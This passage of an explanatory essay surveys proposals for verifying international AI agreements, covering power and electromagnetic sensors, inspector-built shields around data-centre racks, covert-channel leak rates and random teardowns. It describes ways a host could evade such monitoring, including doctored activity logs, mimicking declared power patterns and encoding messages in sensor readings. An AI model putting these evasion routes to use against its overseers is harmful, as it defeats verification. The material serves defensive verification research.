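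A similar device for computers could start with the 10 Hz filter suggested earlier for hiding a model's layers. A resistor R and a capacitor C make a filter that begins to cut off at

f = 1 / (2πRC)

which is about 10 Hz for 16,000 ohms and 1 microfarad. In the earlier example, each layer took 15 milliseconds, a rate of about 67 Hz. One filter stage weakens a variation at that rate by only 17 dB, so a designer would put several in a row. Deciding whether the remaining signal comes from AI training is harder to do without a processor. Classifiers like those in the earlier experiments are software, and the chip that runs them would be as hard to check as any other.

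*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification (2016)* tests a different approach, proposed by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in which the instrument never records the secret. The host secretly loads each detector with a starting count. If a real warhead would add 300 counts to one detector and 450 to another, the host starts them at 700 and 550. A real warhead then brings every detector to 1,000, apart from random variation, so the inspector sees only identical numbers. A fake leaves some counts too high or too low. The inspector chooses at random which set of detectors to use on a trusted reference warhead and which on the object under test, so the host cannot adjust the starting counts to suit a fake.

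In principle, an inspector could subtract a hidden reference recording from a GPU's supply current in the same way and look for anything left over. But the timing of a GPU's work varies from run to run, whereas a warhead does not change during the measurement. Even an honest operator's run would therefore leave a remainder, and its shape might reveal part of the secret.

### What AI proposals expect from sensors

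Most proposals for verifying AI agreements give emanations a small role. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, including satellite images, customs records and whistleblowers, but no close-range sensors. Inspectors in a data centre would compare the chips' identifiers with the host's inventory, read activity logs and look for signs of tampering. Wasil and colleagues suggest monitoring electricity use, mainly from the grid, but expect this to reveal only large violations. A host might escape notice by putting its data centre inside a power plant.

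They think inspectors would probably need activity logs from the chips to detect a forbidden training run, and they name doctored logs as a way to cheat. A sensor could help catch doctored logs. If the log shows that a GPU was idle all night but a probe on its power cable shows full load, the log is wrong.

Wasil and colleagues suggest inspecting at short notice or stationing inspectors permanently at a facility, so that the host doesn't have time to prepare. START I, a US–Soviet nuclear treaty, allowed permanent monitoring of some sites. Its successor, New START, allowed each side 18 inspections a year, but Kowitt and colleagues note that it expired in February 2026.

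In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report from 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues are more doubtful about observing computers from outside. They argue that the same chips can run almost any computation, so inspectors can learn little about whether a data centre's work is allowed from its size and type of hardware. They add that classifying workloads reliably is very difficult, even with plenty of data about hardware use and a host that hides nothing. Gargiulo and Kulp's later result, 97% accuracy on one GPU, suggests that this assessment is too pessimistic for known workloads on a cooperative host's machine. The result does not show what would happen if the host tried to deceive the sensor.

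*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes the most detailed role for sensors. It proposes six largely independent ways to check compliance, one of which uses sensors for power, temperature and electromagnetic fields. The sensors would help to measure how much computing a facility has done, though not to identify a model. Inspectors could then compare the total with what the host has declared.

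The simplest method is to count the hours for which chips are active. Suppose a host declares a training run of 10²⁴ operations on chips that can each perform 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. Well-written training software commonly reaches about 50% of that peak, so the run should take

10²⁴ / (3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.5) ≈ 556,000 chip-hours

If the sensors record 794,000 chip-hours, 238,000 of them (30%) are unexplained. They might belong to a secret project, but an honest host whose software reached only 35% of the peak would also need 794,000. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help such hosts make their software more efficient.

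Another method estimates the number of operations from the energy used:

operations = ∫ P(t) · η(t) dt

where P is the power in watts and η the number of operations per joule. The difficulty is η, which changes with the type of calculation, the memory traffic and the temperature. Baker and colleagues suggest that magnetic sensors might help to estimate it. Training software also often repeats calculations to save memory, so a host could pass off secret work as repetition unless the agreement limited how much it could claim.

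Inspectors could also compare each chip's pattern of power use or network traffic with the pattern that the declared job should produce. This proposal is the closest to the experiments in the earlier sections. Its main weakness is that a host might finish the declared job in fewer chip-hours while imitating its usual pattern, and use the saved time for something else. Baker and colleagues recommend research into whether this is possible.

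Accuracy depends on the number of sensors. A few sensors can cover a whole data centre, but they also pick up fans, pumps and network equipment. Measuring every chip separately could take millions of sensors and might require changes to the servers. Baker and colleagues consider one sensor per rack a possible compromise if inspectors can accept larger errors. They expect methods that use external devices to suit the early years of an agreement best, because AI will later need less computing power to reach a given ability, so small amounts of undeclared computing will matter more.

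The proposals for AI agreements would protect the host much as the test-ban rules do. Both sides would examine the sensor's design, the host could take apart a random sample of the sensors, and inspectors would read the data on site under supervision.

Baker and colleagues would check the declared work by rerunning random parts of it on separate computers that both sides trust. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also relies on random checks, using records that the host must commit to in advance. Harack and colleagues would build special verification hardware into data centres and send the confidential checks to a jointly verified facility. They conclude that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing if an agreement started today, but a few years of serious work could make it possible. They compare this with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range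 missiles, for which engineers began developing verification equipment years before the signing.

The methods would also support one another. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its report on verification mechanisms points out that inspectors who sampled a data centre's work during a temporary visit would learn which patterns of power use and network traffic are innocent, and could then monitor it from outside much more effectively.

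### A shield that belongs to the inspectors

Several of these proposals use network taps, which copy the data passing between AI chips or between a data centre and the outside world. Taps are useful only if the data cannot take another route. Harack and colleagues consider this very hard to prove, because a host could hide a tiny transmitter almost anywhere.

In May 2026, MIRI's technical governance team proposed that inspectors build their own shield around the racks, leaving monitored optical links as the only practical way for data to get in or out. The shield is meant to stop a host from running a forbidden job behind it and secretly sending out the results. It would suppress the same kinds of signals that earlier sections discuss collecting.

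MIRI does not try to block every signal. It would accept a hidden leak of a few thousand bits a second, because large AI models involve so much data. At 5,000 bits a second, copying a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would take

70 × 10⁹ × 8 / 5,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁸ seconds

or about three and a half years. The chips behind the shield also could not exchange data fast enough to take part in an ordinary training run elsewhere.

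Text is much more compact. At 5,000 bits a second, a host could send about 54 megabytes a day, enough for millions of words. A host that used a forbidden model to write software or plan research might still get the model's answers out. MIRI describes such a rate as borderline useless for secretly sharing the work of running a model between sites, especially if inspectors regularly wipe the machines' memory, but that assessment does not cover a host that needs only the finished text.

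The possible routes include radio, sound, power cables, cooling pipes, hidden optical fibres and people carrying devices in or out. MIRI would combine metal enclosures and filters with artificial noise, sensors that listen for unexpected signals, guards and surprise inspections. A version of the earlier formula for channel capacity shows how shielding and noise work together:

C ≤ B · log₂(1 + a · P / N)

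P is the strongest signal a host could send unnoticed, a is the fraction that gets through the shield, and N is the noise the inspectors add. To keep C below 1,000 bits a second in a band 1 GHz wide, the signal that gets through must be about 62 dB weaker than the noise. Inspectors who add enough noise can achieve this with a cheaper enclosure than a 100 dB shielded room.

This answers part of Harack and colleagues' objection, because the inspectors no longer have to prove that no transmitter exists. But they still have to estimate P. When the signal is this weak, C is almost proportional to P, so a transmitter ten times as powerful as the inspectors assumed would leak about 10,000 bits a second.

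MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight NVIDIA racks. At $4 million a rack, that is 0.1% to 0.5% of the equipment's cost. The largest uncertainty is the price of power-line filters, which manufacturers now mostly make to order.

The estimate leaves out guards and inspections, which could cost far more. If a fraction p of the racks contain hidden devices, and a teardown always finds them, the chance of catching at least one in n randomly chosen racks is

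1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Ten teardowns have a 65% chance of finding at least one device if one rack in ten contains one, but only a 10% chance if one in a hundred does. Reaching 95% in the second case would take about 300 teardowns, which would destroy equipment worth $1.2 billion if no rack survived being taken apart. MIRI therefore expects teardowns to work mainly as a deterrent. Its plan assumes that the host will cheat only if it is unlikely to be caught, because one discovery could end the agreement.

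The proposal rests on a three-week study of published research, and MIRI recommends that countries build a prototype and let experts try to defeat it before trusting the design. A separate Oxford proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, covers the permitted links. Its taps would record a short digital fingerprint of all passing data, so an auditor could later demand the original data and check it against the fingerprint. A gateway device would remove messages hidden in the timing or electrical details of the traffic.

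### Evidence inside, silence outside

A single agreement could use emanations as evidence and also suppress them as leaks, as long as the sensors are inside the shield. Baker and colleagues propose doing both at different sites, with sensors in the host's data centre and, if necessary, a large metal enclosure around the separate computers that check the host's confidential data.

A radio receiver in the same enclosure as the racks would pick up mostly the artificial noise, but the inspectors know exactly what they are transmitting and can subtract it. MIRI cites an experiment in which ordinary radios reduced their own interference by 39 dB this way. The inspectors could also pause the noise briefly at moments the host cannot predict. A current probe on a power cable might avoid most of the problem, since the training rhythm is far slower than the signals that the radio noise is meant to hide.

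A host could also leak information through the sensors by varying the load on its chips to encode a message in the readings, then recovering the message from its own copy. Paragraph 61(e) of the test-ban Protocol protects a host by giving it copies of all measurements, which would make this easy if an AI agreement adopted the paragraph unchanged.

An information barrier would reduce this risk. Eight NVL72 racks contain 576 GPUs. If a sensor on each GPU took 47,000 readings a second, as Maia and colleagues' did, and stored each reading as 12 bits, the sensors would produce about 325 million bits a second in total. That is tens of thousands of times the leak that MIRI would accept. If each sensor instead gave one yes-or-no answer a minute, the total would be less than 10 bits a second.

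Whether an agreement needs both depends on what it prohibits. Sensors and an inventory might be enough to enforce a limit on total computing, and a shield would add little. A rule about which models may run, or what they may do, would require network taps, which need a shield to be reliable. A host that already plans to shield its racks against spies might accept such a rule more readily, provided it could test the inspectors' equipment.

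As of December 2026, no agreement in force gives international inspectors the right to measure the emanations of AI computers or to build a shield around them. Baker and colleagues expect hosts to be able to evade the technical methods until research and testing have progressed substantially. They think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner, because these need no new hardware.
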